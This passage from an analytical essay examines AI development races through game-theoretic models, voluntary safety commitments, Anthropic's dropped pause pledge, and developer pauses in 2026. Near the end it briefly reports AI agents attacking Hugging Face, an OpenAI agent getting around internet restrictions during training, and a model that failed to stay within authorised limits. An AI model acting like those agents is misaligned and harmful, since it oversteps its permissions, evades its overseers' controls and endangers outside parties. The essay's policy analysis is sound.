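The second row uses the simulations' figures, in which ordinary sales are worth 4 per step and the prize 100. Even if every customer left the unsafe developer during the race, it would lose little compared with the prize. If so many customers waited for the safe product that its developer got half the prize, finishing first would bring no advantage, and private and shared interests would no longer conflict.

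The case in the third row happens in real markets. Britain's de Havilland launched the first jet airliner, the Comet, in 1952, but fatal crashes grounded it, and Boeing later sold far more jets. A careful developer can wait for its rival to fail in this way only if the market survives the failure.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) contrasts AI with vaccines. A company that rushes a vaccine can't collect the prize until the authorities approve the vaccine and people trust it, so the company has to show that it followed the safety procedures. The winner of an AI race can usually just release its system. Customers who prefer safety therefore have to make finishing first insufficient to collect the prize, and they may need an authority's help to do that.

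*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also identifies the prize as the main problem. It considers a scenario with three leading companies, in which development at full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, or 25% in a milder version, with both figures chosen for illustration rather than estimated. In every case it reports, removing the contest for the prize closes most of the gap between how developers behave when racing and how they would behave if they coordinated.

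### More competitors, more danger

In a race, extra competitors can make everyone less safe, even though ordinary customers benefit from having more suppliers to choose from. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". Being first is enormously valuable, and no customer gets to choose a slower, safer firm.

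If more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

Firms don't stop "because other firms are racing," said Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Suppose, as an invented example, that winning is worth 100 if all goes well, and that there is a 60% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, including those that stayed out. Even the winner can then expect 40 − 60, or −20. But a firm that stays out while its rivals go ahead can expect −60. If it joins as one of four equal competitors and raises the risk to 62%, it has a one in four chance of the prize and can expect about −52. Joining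 is therefore the better choice for each firm, so they all join.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this logic to catastrophes that hurt the winner and the loser equally. The harm appears on both sides of each developer's comparison and cancels out, so developers in the model release their systems as if the danger weren't there, however large it is. Klein and Leffler's sellers ignored harm beyond their own future profits, but they could protect those profits by being careful. In this model, a careful developer still loses everything if its rival is careless.

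Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. The extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but they make it more dangerous when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Customers' money is one of these resources. Customers who reward a careful developer may hope to pay for more care, but in a crowded race the developer could spend much of their money on keeping up.

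### When customers prefer a proven product

*AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), gives customers a larger role. In its model, two firms can each launch an AI product now or test it first and launch later. If both launch at the same time, they split the market equally, with no difference in price or quality between them. If only one launches early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other arrives.

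Choi and colleagues attribute an early firm's larger share mostly to the data it collects and the difficulty of switching. But they note that the larger share can also reflect a premium for safe technology, because customers have seen the early product work. In that case, customers' preference for safety encourages firms to launch before they know whether their products are safe.

This example uses their formulas with invented figures. In each period the market is worth 100 if the product is safe, and an unsafe product costs the firms that sell it 100 in liability. There is a 52% chance that both firms' products are unsafe; otherwise both are safe. Testing for one period reveals which.

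A single firm would wait, since an early launch loses 4 on average and the firm would learn nothing from it that it couldn't learn from testing. Two firms can expect 24 each if both wait and 22 each if both launch early. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market a firm keeps if it launches early.

| Early firm's later share | Launching alone | Waiting while the rival launches | Result |
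|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29.6 | 14.4 | Both launch early |
| 55% | 22.4 | 21.6 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 52% | 21.0 | 23.0 | Both wait |

With a share of 70%, each firm launches early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had both waited. At 55%, neither firm would launch early if it expected the other to wait, but the fear of being left behind is enough to make both do so.

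Customers could stop this race if they judged firms on their behavior as well as on how their products turned out. If they penalized the early firm for launching an untested product, even one that proved safe, by giving it only 40% of the market, launching alone would bring 15.2 and both firms would wait. But it is a lot to ask customers who only want a product that works to turn down one they now know is safe.

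Competing firms may also delay a launch. When tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to discover the dangers first, and the product arrives later than would suit both. A race is more likely when tests are good, an early launch wins a lot of customers, and the firms build on similar technology. Choi and colleagues find that liability law can bring the firms' joint interests into line with society's, but that each firm may still launch too early in an attempt to get ahead of the other. They suggest helping rivals catch up, for example through public support for open models, or regulating risky releases directly.

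### Promises to go slowly together

Developers might escape a race by agreeing in advance to take precautions. In the model of voluntary commitments by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, an agreement between two developers holds only if both accept it. A developer that accepts and then cuts corners can face a punishment that slows it down, while one that declines is free to cut corners openly.

Safety agreements backed by punishment work well if punishing a partner does little to slow the punisher. When the risk is low, most developers decline to make an agreement and move fast. At some higher risks, safety is better for everyone, but imitating successful competitors leads developers away from it. In the lower part of that range, the most successful developers are those that commit to safety, keep their word and punish partners that don't. At higher risks, developers are safe even without an agreement.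 An institution that punishes broken promises gets similar results. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promise to be safe and then break the promise.

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, argues that companies should be able to opt out of such agreements without penalty, so that regulators don't suppress useful risks. This argument suits risks that affect only the company taking them, but people living near a dangerous laboratory can't opt out of the risk when its owner opts out of the agreement.

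Developers may be able to slow down together even without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two firms in which safety research advances at a steady pace. Once AI capabilities get ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the firms are level with each other and not too far ahead of the research, both may pause to let it catch up, because each expects that if it resumes, the other will too. But racing at full speed can also be a stable outcome, even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, and under some conditions it is the only one.

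Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a developer that goes first. If it can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals feel less pressure and slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But the rivals have no reason to believe the commitment unless the developer is unable to reverse it.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy once included a commitment of this kind, which was to pause the development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic removed this commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

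The company's stated reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. This may well be true, but a company that simply didn't want to lose business would say the same. The new policy resembles the successful strategy in the commitment model, which is to act safely with a partner that has promised to do the same and to move fast otherwise. However, Anthropic had no such partner, and there was nobody to punish a partner that broke its promise.

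The change also shows that the company's earlier promise could have done little to reassure rivals. A company that can rewrite its own policy hasn't made the kind of commitment that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mean.

### The pauses of 2026

Yet developers slowed down several times later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training for its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

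These pauses are evidence against the idea that a two-week delay loses a developer the race. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large training run, and doesn't seem to have fallen far behind. Anthropic was slowing some of its own work at about the same time, which helped. Nobody had arranged this, but a developer that pauses loses less ground to its rivals if they pause too.

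The developers mostly paused after their own systems had misbehaved. OpenAI and Anthropic faced angry officials and possible lawsuits, and neither could be sure its next model wouldn't do something worse. So they had selfish reasons to stop, even though most of the victims were outsiders. The pledge Anthropic dropped would have required more, because it applied before anything had gone wrong.

OpenAI's decisions in September look more expensive. After one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved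 GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. OpenAI evidently thought it could tolerate falling behind for a while. But an agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so the company may have been protecting its customers as much as anyone else. A harder test would be whether it would hold back a model that customers love and that endangers only other people.
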